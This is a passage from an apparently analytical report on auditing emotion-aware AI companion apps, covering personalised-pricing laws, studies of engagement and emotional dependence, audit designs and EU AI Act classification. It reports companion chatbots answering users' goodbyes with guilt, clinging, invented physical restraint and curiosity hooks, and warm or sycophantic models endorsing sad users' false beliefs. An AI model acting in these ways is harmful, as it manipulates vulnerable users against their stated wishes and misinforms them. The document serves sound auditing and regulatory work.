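Test accounts can show which offers the app makes but not how real customers respond to them. A regulator with access to the company's records can also replay past pricing decisions with the distress score held constant. The regulator should also check whether the pricing software uses predictions of who will cancel, because the model that makes them may have learned to use mood as a predictor.

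### Laws on algorithmic pricing

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces shops to attach an alarming notice to prices that are often discounts. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

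The notice does not tell buyers which data the company used, so someone who paid more on a bad day would not learn why. The law also exempts discounts below the contract price for existing subscribers, so it does not cover many renewal and cancellation offers, where a subscription business can vary prices the most.

In 2026 several legislatures moved from requiring disclosure of personalised pricing to banning it. Godoy (2026) reported in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* that state lawmakers passed the One Fair Price Act in June. The bill would ban prices based on data traceable to a person or device, such as browsing history, income or real-time location. This would seem to cover a distress score attached to an account. Discounts for groups such as seniors and teachers would remain legal, as would loyalty programmes, which companies could use to keep making personalised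 offers. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Godoy that the bill improved on bans already passed in Maryland and Connecticut but still had flaws. Governor Kathy Hochul was then reviewing the bill, so an assessor would need to check whether she has signed it.

New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed the Fair Price Protection Act in July, banning surveillance pricing for groceries. According to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026), the law covers personal data collected online and, in shops, through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring. It would probably cover a shop camera that estimated a customer's mood. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls the law one of the nation's strongest, but because it focuses on groceries, it may not cover a chatbot subscription. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance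 Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the law also freezes new electronic shelf labels for a year.

New York City's measure fits an app more closely. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that the City Council approved by a wide margin a measure barring companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods or services. A California bill to restrict individual prices set with personal data and AI was still pending in August, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported the bill. Where no pricing law applies, the FTC's unfairness test may still apply.

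### The example app

If the companion app's million users reacted to prices as in the revenue example, raising the price from $10 to $14 for all 135,000 flagged users would lose about $20,000 a month, because most of them are not in distress. If the company instead flagged only the surest cases, using a stricter setting with 40% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it would flag 20,000 distressed users and 19,000 others, and the surcharge would earn about $13,000 a month. The company therefore has a commercial incentive to charge more to the people whose distress is easiest to detect.

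The assessor should run the matched accounts from New York City, where the disclosure law already applies and the Council has approved a ban. If distressed accounts receive fewer discounts, the assessor should repeat the test with the score disconnected, as in the test of sponsored suggestions, to find out whether the score is the cause.

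## Measuring engagement and dependence in companion apps

A company that charges everyone the same price can still profit from a user's mood by keeping the user talking. Advertising and small in-app purchases bring in more money with each extra conversation. Under a flat subscription, another hour of chat adds computing costs but no immediate revenue, so it is profitable only if people who talk more are slower to cancel.

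Heavier users are probably worth more to companion app companies because they tend to stay longer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed (an odds ratio of 1.95, where 1 would mean no difference). Using it mainly for companionship made almost no difference (1.03). Small changes in the cancellation rate can noticeably change revenue. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays ten months and pays $100 at $10 a month. Cutting cancellations to 8% raises that to $125.

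Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that feeling less socially connected predicted a later increase in social use of chatbots. No published study appears to show whether distress on a particular evening predicts a longer session that evening. A company that stores distress scores with session times could quickly check this, and an assessor should ask whether it has.

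### Replies to a goodbye

The user's wishes and the company's interest conflict most plainly when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps announced that they were leaving. The study then tested how six popular apps reply to these messages.

The researchers held 200 short, casual conversations on each app, using new accounts or fresh chats so that the app's memory of one would not affect the next. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. Two coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, produced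 none, so a companion app can evidently do without them.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the character would suffer (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted that the user would miss something by leaving (16%). In 13%, the character described physically restraining the user, for example by grabbing an arm. In 3%, it ignored the goodbye and kept talking.

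The overall figure depends on the version of the paper and on which apps are included. In *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*, Tangermann reported 43% from an earlier version. The later version gives 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) for the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers the share to 31%.

The 37.4% figure has a margin of error of about 3.0 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.374 × 0.626 / 1,000)). The calculation uses 1,000 replies because the percentage excludes 200 of the 1,200. This margin treats the replies as independent, but replies from the same app are clearly similar. If the five apps stand for companion apps in general, the real sample size is five, and the spread between their rates gives a margin of about 25 points. A fair estimate for the industry is therefore somewhere between an eighth and three-fifths. For a single app,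 200 conversations are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 to 7 points, which is what an auditor needs.

As far as anyone can tell, none of this was emotion-aware targeting. The conversations were casual and the researchers did not vary the user's mood, so the only trigger for the replies was the user's goodbye. The replies were emotional in content, but an app could produce them without estimating how the user felt. Whether lonely users get more of these replies than cheerful users is still unknown but would be easy to test.

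There is better evidence that a user's mood affects a warm chatbot's accuracy. The models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained for warmth were especially likely to endorse the false beliefs of sad users. To make the training replies warmer, the researchers instructed a model to rewrite them so that they validated the user's feelings and sounded like a trusted friend, but to preserve every factual detail. The models trained on these replies still became less reliable. A company that only wants to make its companion kinder could therefore make it more likely to misinform sad users.

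### Why people stay after saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether manipulative replies work. In the main one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, picked at random. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

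In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows both sets of averages.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
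| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The widely quoted "14 times more" messages comes from the second row. It is the increase over the neutral farewell, so the total is nearly 16 times the neutral figure. That figure is close to zero, so even a small increase produces a large ratio. The hint added 3.4 messages and 82 seconds.

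In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57, so enjoyment was not why people stayed. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat. With the other replies, anger helped explain the extra messages, many of which were corrections or protests. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, in which three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Over 40% replied politely, and some of them reassured the character.

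The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues randomised the replies, but participants rated their own anger and curiosity after the conversation, and those who had stayed may have attributed this to curiosity in hindsight. The goodbyes were also artificial, because paid participants sent them on instruction, while real users may have their own reasons to leave, such as work the next morning.

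The last column of the table shows that the hint, which kept people longest, did not increase their desire to quit, while the clinging and arm-grabbing replies did. Companies that watch cancellations and complaints will therefore tend to drop those replies and keep the hint. An assessor who relies on complaints will miss the hint, just as they would miss Aura's changes of style.

### Results from random assignment

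Dependence takes weeks to develop, so an extra minute of chat after a goodbye is little evidence of it. Several longer trials have randomly assigned people to different chatbots or to none, and these give the best evidence of how a product affects its users.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial in this area for MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to the abstract as revised in October 2025, the assigned conditions had no significant effects. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did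 worse, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so the trial could not show that heavier use was the cause. It also could not show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than having none, because every participant had one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's personality more precisely. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction v in those numbers that makes replies more relationship-seeking, with more simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They then added a multiple of it to the model's internal state h:

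h′ = h + λv

The trial assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a model, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from λ = −1, which was cold and formal, to λ = 1, which openly sought a relationship with the user. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would be at about 0.28 on this scale.

At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session that gap had shrunk to 4 points, but the gap in attachment had grown. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month. Participants' desire for future AI companionship was also about 6 points higher. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a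 pattern familiar from research on addiction. The effects peaked at a moderate setting of about 0.5, because the most effusive version put people off.

Making the chatbot seek a relationship had no measurable effect on mental health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between users of the relationship-seeking and cold versions, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a sizable benefit is unlikely. People assigned to talk about emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people assigned to talk about politics. This may reflect a missed benefit more than a harm, because the political group did better than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the emotional group did about the same as them. But people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. People felt slightly better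 straight after talking to the warmer versions, but this effect faded over the weeks. A company that surveys users only at the end of a session would record the improvement in mood but not its fading or the lack of benefit to mental health.

Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. If the two trends moved entirely at random, each of the four groups would contain a quarter of participants, so that share is not alarming in itself. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, as they would be in a companion app, there was one more for every 11 people. The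 participants were ordinary adults in a supervised study, and the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis.

Flattery may also affect relationships with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week experiment on a representative American sample. By the end of the experiment, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives. When participants could choose between styles of reply, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, rather than for the quality of its advice, so user preference is a poor justification for a companion's design.

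In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the difference was still there two weeks after the study (0.16). The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. General wellbeing and mood did not change significantly.

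This is a small effect, and the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and some may have expected to feel better. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the others, although correcting for this gave similar results. The main weakness is that 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. People who stop using AI for work may talk to colleagues instead, so the result may not apply to companion users, some of whom might lose their only conversation of the day.

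### What heavy users chose for themselves

Studies of heavy users report worse outcomes than the trials do, but they cannot separate the app's effects from differences in who uses it heavily. In a hypothetical app with 1,000 users, 200 were lonely before they joined, and the app has no effect on loneliness. Half the lonely users become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the rest. There are then 180 heavy users and 820 light users, with 100 lonely people in each group. In a survey, 56% of heavy users and 12% of light users would be lonely, and a journalist might well conclude that the app causes loneliness.

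In Zhang and colleagues' year-long Character.AI survey, heavier use at the end of the year was associated with less time spent with people in person, which in turn was associated with lower wellbeing. This indirect link is weak. Through it, someone whose use was one standard deviation higher would have wellbeing about one-fiftieth of a standard deviation lower. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing at the same time, so a bad year could have come first and led to both heavier use and less time with people. Adjusting for people's wellbeing at the start reduced this problem but did not remove it. The survey also lost 63% of its original sample, and the most intensive users were among the least likely to return.

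Folk and Dunn examined whether social chatbot use came before or after feelings of isolation, and the results depended on the measure they used. With a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more isolation later. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only the reverse: people who felt disconnected used chatbots more afterwards. Both could be true, and a loop in which lonely people turn to an app that leaves them a little lonelier would be worse than either alone. But the broader measure is more stable, and it supports only the first part of that loop, in which lonely people turn to the app.

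Some users may be at much greater risk than the average user. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. For OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated checks for emotional cues on more than three million real conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. A random sample would contain hardly any of them, so an audit should oversample the heaviest users. The analysis also confirms that a chatbot company can identify these users with software.

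### Evidence that companions help

De Freitas also led the main study in favour of companion apps, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that in the study's experiments, talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Loneliness fell after single sessions and in a week-long study, apparently because participants felt heard. The review also describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing relative to students without one.

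A two-week trial reported in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) had less encouraging results. Researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a random fellow student every day, chat with a supportive AI friend, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only texting a person reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The review notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Either could have biased the result in favour of texting a person.

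These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies differed in length and in what they compared companions with. Relief is clearest within a session or a week, and when the comparison is a solitary activity such as watching videos. It looks weaker over two to four weeks, and when the comparison is contact with a person. The six-week result is the exception, but its comparison group had no app, so some of the improvement could have come from taking part in something new. No published trial has randomly assigned lonely people to a commercial companion or to nothing and followed them for a year.

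An assessor should still take the benefit seriously. For a housebound user at three in the morning, the realistic alternative to the app may well be YouTube rather than human company. If a company removes a companion's warmth to prevent dependence, that user loses something, and an audit that covers only the app's harms would not record the loss.

### Measures for an audit

Emotional dependence means that a user relies on a chatbot for emotional support and either finds it hard to cut back or lets it displace other relationships. Daily minutes of use don't measure either of these problems. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day did not benefit more from giving it up, but people who had held an account for longer did. Affection is also different from dependence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about romantic love for AI in *Measuring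 Love Toward AI*, but a user can score high on it without being dependent. Four other measures come closer to capturing dependence.

The assessor can repeat the farewell test on the product under audit and also vary the user's mood, which the original test did not do. Half the conversations are neutral, half express distress, and all end with the same goodbye. If the app answers 37% of neutral goodbyes with pressure to stay, detecting a rise to 47% for distressed users takes about 380 conversations of each kind, by the usual formula with 80% power. The coders should not know which kind they are reading. They also need a separate category for appropriate concern, because a goodbye that sounds suicidal ought to get a reply that urges the user to seek help.

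The company can use its logs to measure how real users respond to pressure to stay when they say goodbye. It can randomly give some accounts a plain farewell instead, then compare the two groups' subsequent messages, the time of their next visit and their cancellations over several months. Most users leave without saying goodbye, so the assessor should also look at notifications sent soon after a chat breaks off.

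**Replies to stated plans to cut down.** A user who says "I'm only going to talk to you at weekends" is trying to cut down, which dependence makes difficult. No published study appears to have tested how companions reply to such plans, but the farewell method could easily be adapted to do so. The assessor writes a few dozen plans, such as deleting the app for a month, limiting it to half an hour a day or seeing a sister instead on Thursday evenings. Coders mark whether each reply supports the plan, ignores it or argues against it.

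Test accounts should stay open for a few weeks after the app replies, because an app can warmly praise a user's plan to spend time away and then send notifications during that time. The assessor counts the notifications, discounts and "I miss you" messages that arrive in the hours when the user said they would be away, and compares the total with that for accounts that went equally quiet without announcing a plan.

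**Use during distress.** For each user, the assessor subtracts average session length when calm from average session length when distressed. Errors in the distress score will shrink this gap. With the detector from the accuracy section, about 30% of flagged sessions are truly distressed and about 1% of unflagged ones are. If real distress adds 20 minutes to a session, the logs will show a gap of only about 6 minutes:

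20 × (0.296 − 0.012) = 5.7

An error in the opposite direction arises because a detector that checks every message has more chances to go wrong in a long session. If it wrongly flags 1% of calm messages, it will flag 10% of calm sessions with ten messages and 39% of those with fifty. Distress will then seem more common in long sessions even if mood has no effect on length. Scoring only the first few messages of every session largely avoids this.

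A real gap may still have a harmless explanation, because people reasonably talk for longer when they are upset. The company can test whether the product is prolonging those conversations by switching off the features that extend them, such as closing questions and cliffhangers, in a random half of the flagged sessions. If sessions get shorter and users feel no worse the next day, the extra time was not helping them.

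The trial by Zhao and colleagues is a good model for measuring wellbeing after withdrawal. Volunteers stop using the companion for either 14 days or one day, and report loneliness, mood and time spent with other people before, during and after the break. Several measurements are necessary because the course of the change matters. Users who feel bad for a few days and then recover may have been dependent. Those who feel worse throughout were probably getting something from the app that they could not replace. If users feel better from the start and spend more time with other people, that suggests the app was replacing some of that time.

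An effect as small as 0.10 standard deviations needs a large trial. The number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. For d = 0.10 this is about 1,570. Adjusting for each person's loneliness at the start helps a great deal, and if early and late scores correlate at 0.7 the number falls to about 800. Dropouts come on top. Zhao and colleagues had planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 and found a third of that, so an assessor should not count on a larger one.

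Kirk and colleagues used two simpler measures that could be added to the same trial. One is a weekly question about how sad the user feels when conversations end. The other is whether participants choose to spend a little extra time on a final goodbye to their chatbot, which 44% did. Those who said goodbye were also much sadder about the separation (66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who didn't), which suggests that the choice tracks attachment.

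Taking a companion app away from someone who depends on it is itself risky. Volunteers should be able to end the break at any time, and researchers should exclude people in crisis and give every participant a person to contact. Excluding people in crisis leaves out some of the users of most concern. For them, it is safer to test a gradual reduction, or a version of the app without the features that prolong use, than a sudden stop.

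### The example app

If a quarter of the companion app's million users said goodbye once a month, and the character replied each time by hinting that it had one more thing to say, the experimental result would imply about 840,000 extra messages a month. Each message could carry a sponsored suggestion, so the company would have an incentive to prolong conversations even if it had never built a distress score.

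The assessor should run the farewell test on the ordinary app and on the version with the score disconnected, using 380 neutral and 380 distressed conversations for each. If distressed users face more pressure to stay only when the score is connected, the company is using its estimate of their feelings to keep them from leaving. If everyone faces the same pressure in both versions, the practice is manipulative but involves no affective inference, so rules about emotion recognition will not apply to it. The 1,600 volunteers for the withdrawal trial would be fewer than one in 600 users, and the company should recruit at least half of them from its heaviest users.

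## Classifying the product under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a short list of practices, permits high-risk systems subject to strict duties, and requires companies to tell people when they use certain other systems. It does not regulate most other AI. The classification of a product that infers emotion depends mainly on which signal the product uses and where people use it, so an assessor can determine much of it from the data-flow inventory. Evidence of the product's effects on people is decisive only for the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people.

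The Act's terms are broad, and the most detailed readings of them come from guidelines by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow the Commission until the Court rules.

### Emotions and biometric data

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one with "the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Biometric data here means personal data resulting from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The EU's data protection law also requires the data to be distinctive enough to identify the person, but the AI Act does not.

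The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "emotion" broadly. Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists examples such as sadness, anger, shame and satisfaction. The Commission adds that a company cannot avoid the definition by calling anger an "angry attitude", and the same presumably applies to a vendor who renames a mood score "receptiveness". Recital 18 excludes physical states, such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a frown or a raised voice, unless the software uses it to infer a feeling.

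| The Commission's example | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre software that judges from the voice whether a customer is angry | Yes | It infers a feeling, whether or not it identifies the caller |
| Game test that reads frustration or amusement from players' faces and posture | Yes | It infers feelings, even though the aim is to improve the game |
| Watch that tracks the wearer's mood from heart rate or voice | Yes | It makes no difference that only the wearer sees the result |
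| Concert cameras that look for a crowd turning aggressive | Yes | The software reads individuals in order to judge the crowd |
| Counter of a news presenter's smiles | No | It records an expression and infers nothing from it |
| Car that detects a drowsy driver | No | Fatigue is a physical state |

The definition therefore covers a voice app that infers from a user's whispering that they are frightened, but not one that merely lowers its volume when the user whispers.

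The reasoning applied to the game test would also make software high-risk when companies use it to film a paid panel watching a commercial, as Affectiva did, because they too infer individual reactions to improve a product. This would be so even though they target nobody. Averaging the results doesn't help if the software analyzes individual faces first. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude only crowd systems that gauge the general noise and mood of a place without inferring any particular person's emotions.

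### Typed messages and spoken ones

A user who types "I can't bear it any more" and a user who says it in a shaking voice may tell a product the same thing, but the Act treats the two differently. According to the Commission's draft, a system that infers emotion from the content or style of typed text does not use biometric data. A system that infers emotion from keystrokes, meaning the way someone types, does. Paragraph 173 applies the distinction to companions. The Act does not classify language-based companions as high-risk in themselves, but a companion that infers emotions from voice or video calls may be. (The paragraph cites point 1(b) of the Act's list of high-risk uses, on biometric categorisation, apparently by mistake for point 1(c), on emotion recognition.)

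Most regulators will probably treat typed messages as outside the definition of biometric data, but this reading could be challenged. The Commission's example for text is software that determines the tone of an article, which is quite different from software that follows one person's private messages for months. Word choice is also behaviour, and the definition includes behavioural characteristics. However, the Commission describes behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills, which fits typing rhythm much better than word choice. Unlike the 2025 guidelines, the 2026 draft also treats stylometry, the measurement of a person's writing habits, as text analysis rather than biometrics.

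On the MuSE monologues, a text model estimated speakers' own valence slightly better than a voice model did, so accuracy does not justify treating text differently from voice or facial data. A better defence is that people choose their words, while a voice or a face can reveal feelings they meant to keep to themselves. This difference is real, but users of a companion app choose their words for the character, not for an advertiser.

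Neither set of guidelines covers a voice product that transcribes speech and then scores only the transcript. Such a product would fall outside the definition by the logic of the text example, because its inference rests on words. If the transcript also includes notes on the speaker's tone, as it did in Hume's EVI, the inference rests partly on the voice and the product falls within the definition.

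### Intentions and secondary functions

The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers intentions as well as emotions, but the Commission barely explains what an intention is. Article 5(1)(f), which bans emotion inference at work and in schools, mentions only emotions. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission nevertheless reads intentions into the ban, which is hard to reconcile with its view that the Act's bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

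The Act's treatment of inferred intentions matters commercially because companies often care less about how customers feel than about what they will do. A model that predicts from a subscriber's voice that she is about to cancel infers an intention from biometric data. On the Act's plain wording, it is an emotion recognition system, even if it does not classify emotions such as sadness. A model that made the same prediction from her payment history would not be one, because payment history is not biometric data.

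It is also unclear how the Act applies to products that respond to emotion only as a secondary function. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider (whoever develops the system or markets it under their own name) defines in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider of an AI companion could argue that its purpose is conversation and that any response to tone is incidental.

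The wording of the Act counts against this argument. Article 3(40), which defines biometric categorisation, excludes functions that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Article 3(39) has no such exception for emotion recognition, although the legislature evidently could have included one. A footnote in the 2025 guidelines also suggests that the workplace ban covers technology that is merely *capable* of inferring emotions when it goes on sale. Read literally, that could cover almost any model that accepts audio, so regulators are unlikely to apply it that way. Splitting the work between vendors does not help a company either, because the draft high-risk guidelines treat components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

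Products that infer emotion implicitly are the hardest to classify. The music recommender that works from keystrokes and mouse clicks uses biometric data, according to the Commission, but its developers could deny that it infers anything. An assessor of such a product needs evidence of both its behavior and its purpose. A paired-input test can show that the user's tone or typing changes the output, and the vendor's marketing may show that the vendor intended this. For example, Google advertises its Live API as offering models that understand emotional expressions, which would be useful evidence of purpose.

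### Workplaces and schools

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban by the imbalance of power in these settings, where an employee or a pupil can seldom refuse. A call centre may therefore use emotion-inference software on its customers, as a high-risk system, but may not use the same software on the staff who answer their calls.

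The Commission interprets both the workplace and education settings broadly. A workplace can be virtual or temporary, and the ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. It covers software that reports the emotional tone of a team's video meetings. It also covers an emotion-sensing language app if a school requires students to use it, but not if someone uses the app independently. Call-centre staff or drama students may practise with emotion recognition if the results cannot affect their promotion or marks.

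The therapeutic exception covers only certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, not the prevention of theft. An employer may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if stress creates a specific danger, but may not then use the data to judge that person's performance. General stress monitoring remains illegal, as do systems that look for burnout or depression among staff.

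A companion app could therefore fall under the ban just by being sold to a new type of customer. If an employer offered a voice companion to staff as a wellbeing benefit, the app's mood detection would probably be illegal, at least if they used it at work or the employer saw the results.

### Why the exemption for minor tasks rarely helps

Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, checks past decisions for patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

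A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption. In the Commission's draft, profiling has three elements: automated processing, of personal data, to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their health, preferences or behaviour. Any emotion recognition system meets the first two, because it is an AI system that uses biometric data, which are personal data by definition. A judgement about how someone feels is hard to describe as anything but an evaluation of that person, which is the third element. A mood score always involves a prediction or judgement, whereas sorting people by age or height may not, and so need not be profiling.

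The European Commission's draft leaves open the possibility, in principle, that an emotion recognition system could qualify for the exemption, while its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat every such system as high-risk unless the Act bans it. The difference will seldom matter, because the draft also says that a system that assigns scores is unlikely to be doing a narrow procedural task. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk label just by having a person review the output. A provider that still claims the exemption must record its reasons, including why the system does no profiling, and register the system in an EU database before launch. An assessor should ask for the record and check the register.

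A high-risk product can still be sold legally, but its provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system for human oversight. Article 15 also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the product generates an emotion score, the assessor should ask what counted as the right answer when its accuracy was measured.

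Biometric systems may also need an independent assessment. Under Article 43 as enacted in 2024, providers can certify their own biometric systems only if they have applied harmonised standards, which are official technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for AI, on quality management, had appeared by then.

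### What users must be told

Under Article 50(3), the deployer of an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it that it is operating. The Commission expects deployers to do this by the time exposure begins, in a form people will notice, such as a pop-up before a game that records the player's face. A line in the terms of use is not enough. Deployers must also inform children, in wording they can understand.

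The duty to inform people also covers later analysis of stored recordings. A company that bought an archive of voice conversations and ran emotion recognition on it would have to inform the speakers, even if they had long since stopped using the product.

Article 50(3) requires the deployer to tell users little. A notice such as "This app analyses your voice to estimate your emotions" would probably be enough. The deployer need not explain why it wants the estimate, although data protection law separately requires companies to disclose their purposes. Nor must it show users what it has inferred, so the requirement falls well short of Picard's affective symmetry. A user could read the notice and still not know that the estimate affects which advertisements appear. Giving notice also does not make an otherwise illegal system lawful.

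Article 50(1) applies regardless of which signal the product uses to infer emotion. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

### Manipulation and vulnerability

The bans in Article 5(1)(a) and (b) do not depend on biometric data, so they can apply to a text companion that the rules on emotion recognition do not cover. But a violation of these bans is much harder to establish.

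To establish a breach of Article 5(1)(a), a regulator must show that the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Each step needs a plausible causal link to the next.

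The company need not have intended any of this. The 2025 guidelines note that a system can learn manipulative techniques by itself, for example from training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a vulnerable minority of users. A provider can defend itself if the manipulation was incidental and it took reasonable precautions. A company that ran a farewell test, saw its character pressing users to stay and changed nothing would struggle to make that defence.

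The Commission gives an example of manipulation that closely resembles emotion-aware targeting, in which a hidden system infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. By contrast, a system that openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support uses lawful persuasion. A product that matches the first example uses a manipulative technique, but the regulator must still prove distortion and harm.

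Distorting a person's behaviour means more than nudging it. Regulators usually assess the effect on the average member of the group that the system targets, but the Commission allows them to look at specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. They can act before the effect occurs if there is enough evidence that it is likely. Since no published field trial shows that adapting to mood increases purchases, that evidence would have to come from the company's own experiments, ideally a three-armed trial.

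Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on individuals must always be material, so the ban is less suited to small harms spread across many people. A surcharge of $4 a month for 135,000 flagged users would probably not qualify, even though it would total $540,000 a month.

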